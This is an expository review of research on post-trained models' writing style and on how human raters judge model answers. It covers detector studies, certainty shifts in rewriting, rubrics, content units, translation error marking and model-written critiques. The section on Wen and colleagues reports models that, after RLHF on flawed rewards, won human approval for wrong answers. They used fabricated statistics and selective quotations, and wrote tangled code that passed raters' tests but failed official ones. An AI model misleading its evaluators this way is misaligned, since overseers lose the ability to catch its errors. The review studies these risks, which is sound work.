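In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same openings to continue, taken from news articles, essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. In all five genres, the post-trained models' continuations overlapped less, word for word, with a large collection of older public text than the base models' did. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones.

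The detector result shows that post-trained text is distinctive, but not necessarily that it is much less human. If developers built the detectors mainly from chatbot answers, the detectors would recognise that style best.

Anand and colleagues also located part of the change inside the models. They averaged the internal activity of each base model and its post-trained version during writing, used the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed that direction while the post-trained model generated text. The share of text that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of 11 models. In two others it fell by less than six points, so a single direction does not capture the style of every post-trained model.

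Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reached a conflicting conclusion after counting 24 features, such as headings, lists and the phrase "delve into". The table shows how often models used these features relative to human text, averaged over all 24. A value of 1 means equally often.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
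| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the overuse worse. That conclusion is too strong, because three of the four averages more than doubled and a few extreme features make the averages very noisy (headings alone contribute about 87 of OLMo's 104.6). The results for the base versions do suggest that some of the familiar chatbot style exists before any rater has judged an answer.

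Post-training can also remove a stylistic feature. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, and the post-trained version wrote none in about 9,200. Headings, lists and similar formatting fell from 28 instances to five. An OpenAI model, by contrast, used about 14 em dashes per thousand words. The Llama comparison covers only ten essay topics, but it suggests that developers' choices in post-training can push style in different directions.

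### Certainty gained and lost in rewriting

Making a text sound more certain could do more harm than adding headings, because raters miss more errors in assertive answers. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrases of single sentences tended to sound more certain than the originals, and this tendency was stronger in paraphrases of whole scientific abstracts. In the abstracts, certainty increased about three to 11 times as often as it decreased, although the researchers had not checked the measure they used there against human judgements.

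When rewriting scientific findings as news, the full-size GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often (31% of cases) than it raised it (15%). Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than it lowered it (32% versus 24%), as did Gemini 3.5 Flash (50% versus 20%). Telling models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

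OpenAI's newer models can add a lot of doubt when a user asks them to prepare a text for criticism. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 for both the originals and GPT-4o. Across all the paragraphs, it also softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%.

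Two PhD students checked the rewrites against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. When asked only to polish the text, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used.

Liao and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns than to the originals. The scores dropped when the researchers removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read. Unlike these AI reviewers, reward models have penalised hedged answers to factual questions. Training on automated ratings could therefore teach a model to hedge or to sound sure, depending on the task and the judge.

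It is uncertain whether human ratings caused the shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured. They cite earlier work on question answering in which models became more likely to use confident phrases after RLHF, and in which human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. These findings fit the idea that raters teach models to sound sure. But Belem and colleagues did not compare base models with post-trained ones, and they note that models may also have learned confident phrasing from science journalism.

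### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained on ratings, which none of the studies above did. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS dataset, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test.

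For the reading task, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they trained a small coding model and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

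Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged model answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The readers had the full passage but only three minutes, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements in error, before | Judgements in error, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
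|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the first reward model, 23.5 with the second, and 18.3 on programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from the model getting different questions wrong.

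Lack of effort does not explain the additional errors either. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of the judges made more errors with the post-RLHF answers.

Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, they were more consistent and supported their conclusions with more convincing fabricated evidence, such as made-up statistics, or with selective quotations. The substance of the arguments changed along with the wording, so this is not clear evidence that wording alone inflates ratings.

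The programs misled people in a different way, by becoming harder to read. In one example, the program from before RLHF was wrong, but it was laid out clearly enough that the judges found the mistake and did not approve it. The program from after RLHF was so tangled that they relied on tests instead and missed the error. It passed all the tests they wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

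Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, judged by the official answers and tests. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that the reading model had little chance to learn anything except persuasion. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it rated the text insufficient to determine the answer in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

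The reward models were never given the story, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then changed the version with Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts. They also had the new language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

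The missing text explains only part of this difference. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered for learning the right answers. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new model or the new instructions may have removed it, but the researchers did not test these separately. This run does not support their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information.

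The original authors replied that they had designed the reward to be flawed. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long document, so a reward model that isn't given the story imitates real raters. They added that cutting long texts is common where computing power is limited, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues point out, however, that the paper did not mention these choices and presented the training as standard practice.

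The reply makes a better case for withholding the story from the reward model than from the language model. Many raters cannot check an answer, but that is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. The original reading experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the relevant facts than of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

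Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their retrained model's remaining errors would be. They also did not rerun the programming training, or the reading experiment with the other reward model. They found that the code for the programming training had cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

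A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original human study. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would then fall from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702). People would accept fewer errors overall but would be less likely to catch a given error. Having people judge the retrained model's answers would show whether this happens.

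## Rating protocols that split the judgement into parts

Developers who want to keep persuasive wording out of their training data can change what they ask raters. Several protocols replace the single overall score with questions about particular qualities, facts or errors. These protocols often make raters agree more, but that doesn't show that wording has lost its influence, because raters also agree when the same cue misleads all of them.

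### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested separate scores on answers with known faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the output by hand. Some answers were accurate and well written, and some were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. In answers about coping with stress, a minor error was an invented meditation expert, and a major one was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

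Wu and Aji asked raters to choose the better of two answers to the same question or call a tie. The raters were 377 crowdworkers, GPT-4 and 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but not necessarily any knowledge of the subjects. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji then repeated the exercise, asking separately which answer was better for accuracy, helpfulness and language.

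They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the wins, counting each tie as half a win. The table shows how often, based on their published ratings, a correct answer with a weakness in style would beat an answer with about three minor factual errors.

| Correct answer | Answer with errors | Question | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
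|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | Overall | 41% | 51% | 35% |
| Short | Long | Accuracy | 40% | 49% | 72% |
| Bad grammar | Good grammar | Overall | 48% | 62% | 8% |
| Bad grammar | Good grammar | Accuracy | 47% | 55% | 54% |

Separate scores changed GPT-4's verdicts a great deal but hardly changed those of crowdworkers, who still judged the long answer with errors to be more accurate than the short correct one. This supports Wu and Aji's report that separate scores helped GPT-4 but did not significantly improve crowd ratings. The experts did not improve on these pairs either, although their sample was small.

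In its written reasons, GPT-4 sometimes identified factual errors but still chose the longer answer. This suggests that it benefited because a separate question about accuracy kept length from outweighing the errors it had found. The crowdworkers mostly seem not to have checked the facts, and splitting the score cannot help with errors that a rater has not noticed.

The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4 judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate queries, while people answered all three questions on the same screen. How much people liked an answer overall could easily have affected all three of their ratings.

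### The halo effect

The halo effect, as psychologists call it, occurs when an overall impression spreads into ratings of particular qualities. It probably explains why Hosking's raters marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, asked students, many of them working teachers, to grade an essay on globalisation out of 100. Some graded a polished essay that did not properly answer the question, and others graded one that answered it fully but contained 20 language errors. Everyone graded first without a rubric (a list of criteria) and then with one. The rubric gave 50 points for understanding and only 10 for spelling, grammar and other mechanics.

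| Graders | Polished essay's lead without the rubric | Polished essay's lead with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Education students | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Business and marketing students | −5.3 | −0.8 |

Graders gave both essays lower marks with the rubric, but the essay that answered the question lost more. The polished essay averaged 18.2 out of 25 for addressing the question, compared with 16.1 for the essay that did address it. The polished essay also averaged 8.7 out of 15 for its citations, although it had none.

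Graders gave credit for citations that were missing, which is hard to explain except as a halo effect. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Graders always used the rubric after grading without it, different people graded the two essays, and few graders had any training in using the rubric. The rubric also set aside 25 points for organisation and clarity, where a grader could fairly deduct marks for bad sentences. The published averages for each criterion cover 287 gradings of the polished essay, but the comparison of grades with and without the rubric covers only 156, and Rezaei and Lovorn do not explain the difference.

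*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that human scores for the fluency of translations and for how well they kept the meaning correlated at 0.69 in one dataset. Such a correlation is not enough to prove a halo effect, because a program that writes smoothly may also translate better. A test for the effect needs texts that are good in one respect and bad in another.

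Organisers can reduce the halo effect by hiding information that raters don't need. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between programs that turned structured data into sentences. Raters judged how natural the sentences sounded without seeing the data, so factual errors could not affect their ratings. Hiding style from people who judge content is harder, because they have to read the words. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that section titles and headings partly swayed experts who compared the content of long literature surveys, and proposes removing such cues before rating.

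### Checking facts one at a time

A narrower question leaves raters less room to judge by general impression. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split a human-written reference summary of each news article into small statements, which they called atomic content units. Crowdworkers then marked whether a model's summary contained each unit, and the score was the share of units present.

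In an invented example, the reference summary is "A fire closed the Hill Street library on Monday. The mayor said repairs would take six weeks." Summary A is "A devastating blaze has forced a much-loved library to close its doors, leaving readers facing an anxious wait." Summary B is "Fire shut Hill Street library Monday. Repairs take six weeks."

| Content unit | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
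| A fire closed a library | Yes | Yes |
| The library is on Hill Street | No | Yes |
| The closure was on Monday | No | Yes |
| Repairs will take six weeks | No | Yes |
| The mayor gave the estimate | No | No |
| Score | 20% | 80% |

Summary A reads better, but the rater doesn't have to judge readability. Agreement between raters was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when similar raters scored whole summaries from 1 to 5.

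Liu and colleagues also compared the unit scores with how much raters liked the summaries, using 100 articles and 12 summarising programs. For one set of ratings, people rated how much they liked each summary without seeing the article. For another, people had the article and rated how well the summary covered its important points. The table shows how the programs' average scores correlated with summary length and with the ratings given without the article.

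| Score | Correlation with length | Correlation with liking, article unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, rated from 1 to 5 with the article | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Content units, adjusted for length | −0.30 | 0.05 |

Giving people the article made little difference to which programs they preferred. In a follow-up with four raters, a person's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with that person's liking scores, but at only 0.19 with other people's coverage scores. Raters seem to have let their tastes influence scores that were supposed to be about content.

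The unit scores look far less open to those tastes, but part of the improvement comes from an adjustment for length:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} \times e^{\min\left(0,\;\frac{1 - L_s/L_r}{\alpha}\right)}$$

*L<sub>s</sub>* is the length of the summary, *L<sub>r</sub>* is the length of the reference, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that is no longer than the reference keeps its full score. Summaries from one program, GSum, averaged 78 words against 55 for the references, and the penalty cut GSum's score from 44.5 to 34.9. Summaries from another program, GLOBAL, averaged 56 words, and its score fell only from 36.4 to 34.1. The penalty therefore reduced the gap between the two programs from 8.1 points to 0.8.

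Liu and colleagues chose *α* to remove the correlation with length, so the lack of correlation doesn't independently prove that the protocol keeps length from inflating scores. The unadjusted averages they published for the 12 programs correlate with length at about 0.76. Counting facts stops a rater from rewarding padding, but a longer summary can still score higher because it has room for more facts.

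The protocol also changed which model ranked first. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got the highest ratings of four models for coverage and for liking, but its summaries contained the fewest content units (27%, against 43% for a program called BRIO). Raters liked the human-written references least. GPT-3's style may have inflated its ratings, but the choice of reference could also explain the difference. BRIO had been trained on reference summaries of this kind, whereas GPT-3 had not and may have picked different facts that were just as important.

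A missing fact lowers the unit score, but an invented one lowers it only through the penalty for length. If Summary B had ended with a false report of an arrest, its unadjusted score would still be 80%. Content units therefore suit tasks with an agreed list of what the answer should contain. Many questions to chatbots have no such list, so raters also have to check those answers for false statements.

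### Marking errors in translations

Machine translation researchers had tried splitting quality judgements into parts before chatbots became popular. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators highlight each error, name its type and label it major or minor. The researchers usually deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error, but only a tenth of a point for most punctuation errors. Other professionals and crowdworkers rated the same translations from 0 to 6.

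Comparing these three sets of ratings can separate the effect of the format from the effect of hiring professionals. A telling case from the English–German test is a human translation deliberately paraphrased to follow the source less literally.

| Raters and format | Paraphrased human translation | Highest-rated machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 4.32 | 3.95 |
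| Professionals, error points (lower is better) | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The ranking of translations changed when professionals replaced crowdworkers on the same scale. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Error marking then swapped only two adjacent places in the professionals' ranking of the ten English–German translations. For Chinese–English, it only broke a tie.

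The format made more difference to scores for individual passages, where the professionals' two kinds of score correlated at only about 0.5. This may be partly because different professionals used each format. Freitag and colleagues also treated the error scores as the standard for judging the other methods, so they could not test whether error marking was more accurate.

*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between annotators who mark errors of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and calls this significantly better than agreement on simpler scales. This gain in agreement doesn't show whether marking errors would keep good prose from swaying untrained raters, because no crowdworkers marked errors in this study. Hosking's crowdworkers did mark errors, and they still missed most of the false claims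 in assertive answers.

### Rubrics for model answers

A rubric for a model answer is usually a list of specific criteria written for one question, such as whether a legal memo names the right filing deadline. Google Research's *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* describes a version for health questions, in which raters answer short yes-or-no questions. Among both experts and non-experts, raters agreed with one another more when using these questions than when using ordinary rating scales, and they took about half as long. These results leave open whether the ratings depend less on style.

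In *JudgmentBench*, the closest thing to a randomised test on people, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. Each lawyer got the tasks in random order and alternated between scoring answers with an expert-written rubric and choosing the better of two answers, starting with a randomly chosen method. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and depth.

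When lawyers gave an overall preference between two answers, they chose the intended higher-quality one in 66.9% of comparisons. Their rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two answers of different quality got the same number of points, so the rubrics may have been too coarse to capture such differences.

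However, the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the better one far more often than lawyers did with either method. Yang and colleagues therefore kept each excellent answer, had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer, and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

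To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it. With *L* for the effect of length and *Q* for everything else,

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Therefore, about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 94%). Some of that share may be deserved, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

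Under the same assumption, the excellent answer would rank first 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. That is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the rubric figure covers more tasks and is not adjusted for length. The rubrics may seem weaker partly because they gave less credit for length. Scoring the lengthened answers with the rubrics would have settled this, but the lawyers did not do so.

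No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned human raters to use either a rubric or an overall preference and measured how fluency or jargon affected their judgements. Researchers could test the effect of jargon with little more than the existing materials. They could show raters circular and complete explanations, each in plain and technical versions, and ask half the raters which explanation is better and the other half whether each one states a mechanism.

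Results are clearer for models that judge answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers gained no advantage when models graded them with a rubric. GPT-4 gave a similar result when it scored accuracy separately, but people may again respond differently. A rubric also does less to restrain raters who still give one overall grade. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) analyses an essay collection in which humans' overall grades correlated at 0.71 with length, though the longer essays may well have been better.

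### The cost of good criteria

The result depends heavily on how well the smaller questions are written. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters chose between answers in 100 pairs. They picked the right one 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, a Google model. Guessing would have given 50%. The raters did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so how much the good rubrics helped compared with having none is unknown, but a bad rubric evidently misleads even experienced raters.

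Models may do better at writing content units, which only restate what a reference already contains. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), people judged model-written units about as good as human-written ones. But the human-written units worked better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts, so the judges had missed a difference that affected the scoring. *QAPyramid* (2024) adds that human writers divide the same text into different units, which makes scores hard to reproduce.

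Liu and colleagues wrote all their units themselves, and their collection took more than 150 hours of in-house work. They could reuse each list of units for every new program that summarised the same article, whereas raters who mark errors have to start again with each text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a protocol for marking factual errors that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. Visitors to Arena compare two answers without pay, which helps explain why overall preference remains so common.

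## Rating protocols that change who rates and what they can check

Splitting a judgement into parts does little about errors the rater has not noticed. A rater might notice more with knowledge of the subject, sources to check against, someone else's written criticism of the answer, or more time. Most studies of these changes have counted the errors people catch without varying the wording of the answers, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether fluency or jargon sways raters less.

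### Specialists and programmers as raters

Neuroscience experts were not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, which makes specialists an obvious choice as raters. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history. They compared pairs of long answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer in each pair and explained why. In pairs that matched a GPT-3 answer with a popular human one, the specialists preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time, averaged over the fields. The figure was 90% in law and economics but 24% in history.

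The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. Specialists mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the specialists' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

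This is weak evidence that specialists judge facts better. The two groups rated different answers to different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given consideration. Specialists who mention factuality can also still misjudge it. One preferred an answer that attributed baldness to hormones and sun exposure because it covered more causes, even though the same specialist noted that genes account for nearly all cases.

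Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. Clarity is a reasonable criterion here, since many of the questions came from a forum for simple explanations. But a specialist may easily understand technical wording that the person who asked would not.

Programmers can also miss errors in programming answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Current models make far fewer such errors, so the study is now more useful for its findings on how people reacted to the errors.

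Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 34.8% of the time and failed to recognise its wrong answers as wrong 39.3% of the time. They could search the web and run code, but they had only 20 minutes and judged answers to about five questions on average.

77.3% of the ChatGPT answers the programmers preferred were wrong. The researchers had picked five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so about 63% would have been wrong if the programmers' preferences were unrelated to correctness. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers only about 20 times, so chance could easily explain the difference. Still, if they had favoured ChatGPT mainly when it was right, the figure should have been well below 63%.

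In Kabir and colleagues' study, seven of the 12 programmers said that logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. The study found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in it, but a study this small could have detected only a strong one. The programmers also recognised ChatGPT's answers about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their choices.

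Experts with deeper knowledge of a subject may be harder to persuade. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts mark irrelevant passages in long AI-written research reports, then showed them where a model judge disagreed and why. Experts who had written the questions themselves switched to the model's verdict less often than experts who had chosen questions in or near their field, and more often called the disagreement subjective. However, only five experts took part, and the study did not establish which verdicts were right.

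The experts also often disagreed about overall quality. When two of them ranked the same reports, they agreed on 55% of the pairs, counting it as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports in one format to reduce the influence of style. They suspect that this made one system's reports less appealing by changing their intended layout, so standardising the format may introduce its own bias.

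None of these studies had specialists and crowdworkers judge the same chatbot answers. The best comparison comes from translation, where Freitag and colleagues gave professionals and crowdworkers the same scale, and the two groups produced different rankings.

### Robust rankings and accurate ones

Another argument for expert raters is that rankings based on their votes may be harder to change. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In those two votes, the second-placed model had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. For MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes.

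One study suggests that expert raters and designed questions made MT-bench's ranking more robust than those of crowdsourced leaderboards. Changing the leader took 2.7% of the experts' votes, compared with less than 0.3% of the votes on every crowdsourced leaderboard in the study. But the experts may have contributed little, because it still took 1.7% of the votes (40 of 2,400) when a language model replaced them as judge. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the top scores are far apart.

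A robust ranking can also be wrong. Suppose two models give equally good answers and 1,000 voters split 505 to 495. Removing 11 of the leader's votes reverses the order. If one model writes in technical language and voters give that wording a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds, the expected split is about 600 to 400. Reversing that order takes 201 removals, about 18 times as many, even though the two models' answers are still equally good.

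A ranking's fragility also does not show that the votes are biased. In Huang and colleagues' data on professional basketball, where writing quality has no effect on results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

### Sources and model explanations

Giving raters something to check an answer against tests their judgement more directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another with facts from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

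There were five groups of 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation with its verdict, a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides, or both the passages and the single explanation. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and the verdict in its single explanation was correct for 78% of the claims.

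The middle columns below split the claims by whether that single explanation was right, even for groups that never saw it. The two overall figures marked "about" are estimates from those columns.

| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct, explanation right | Correct, explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
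| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | About 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages. They may also have done worse than people who saw only the claim (49%), though that difference is less certain. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

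The overall figure flatters the explanations because most of them were right. With *p* for the share of right explanations, and assuming the figures in the middle columns stay the same, explanations and passages give equal accuracy when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.70. If a model is right less often than that, people do better with the passages. Someone who always accepted ChatGPT's verdict would have been right 78% of the time in this experiment, more often than any group, but would have caught none of its mistakes. Raters are there to catch mistakes, so the column for wrong explanations matters more than overall accuracy.

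Showing people arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. In 42% of the reasons they gave, people compared how convincing the two sides were, so the method partly replaced judging one persuasive text with judging which of two was more persuasive. For example, for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, one explanation correctly said he was fifth and the other only repeated the claim.

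Adding the explanation to the passages did not clearly help. People who saw both caught wrong explanations 43% of the time, compared with 54% when people judged the same claims from the passages alone. Chance could explain this difference in groups of 16, but there was no sign that people used the passages to correct the explanation.

When people saw only the explanation and rightly rejected it, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself. That cue may be getting rarer, since arguments for wrong answers in Wen's reading experiment contradicted themselves less after RLHF.

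It also seems to matter whether raters are given evidence or only allowed to look for it. Hosking's crowdworkers could use Wikipedia and Google but still missed most factual errors. Si and colleagues showed raters ten passages with each claim, but the passages contained everything needed to check only 81.5% of the claims, and raters were less accurate on the rest.

### Critiques of the answer

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques describing the faults in summaries that answered a question about a text. Paid workers then looked for faults, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. For one test, other workers had written summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, and they later checked whether the first group had found it and whether that group's other criticisms were valid.

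| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain in hidden flaws found runs from about 4 to 32 points. False alarms also rose, roughly in proportion to the valid criticisms. A false alarm does little harm if someone checks each criticism, but it can unfairly lower an answer's score if nobody does.

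Critiques also lowered ratings of ordinary model-written summaries, from an average of 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share that drew any criticism rose from 54% to 78%. The original ratings may have been inflated. But nobody had established how good these summaries were, and the largest increase was in minor faults, so some workers may have marked good summaries down for trivial reasons.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI later tried the same approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors reviewed the code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques. Both models caught many more of the planted bugs than the unaided contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language.

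Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They deleted many of its comments, and caught about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer invented ones. This doesn't show whether they raised more false alarms than unaided contractors, but the figures for summaries suggest that they might have.

Developers can adjust this balance. CriticGPT's final critique came from a search through 28 samples, which ranked them by

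$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger *λ* favours critiques that raise more points. Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, even though most of the tasks did not involve code. This is direct evidence that developers train on data containing errors that raters missed, whatever the reason they missed them.

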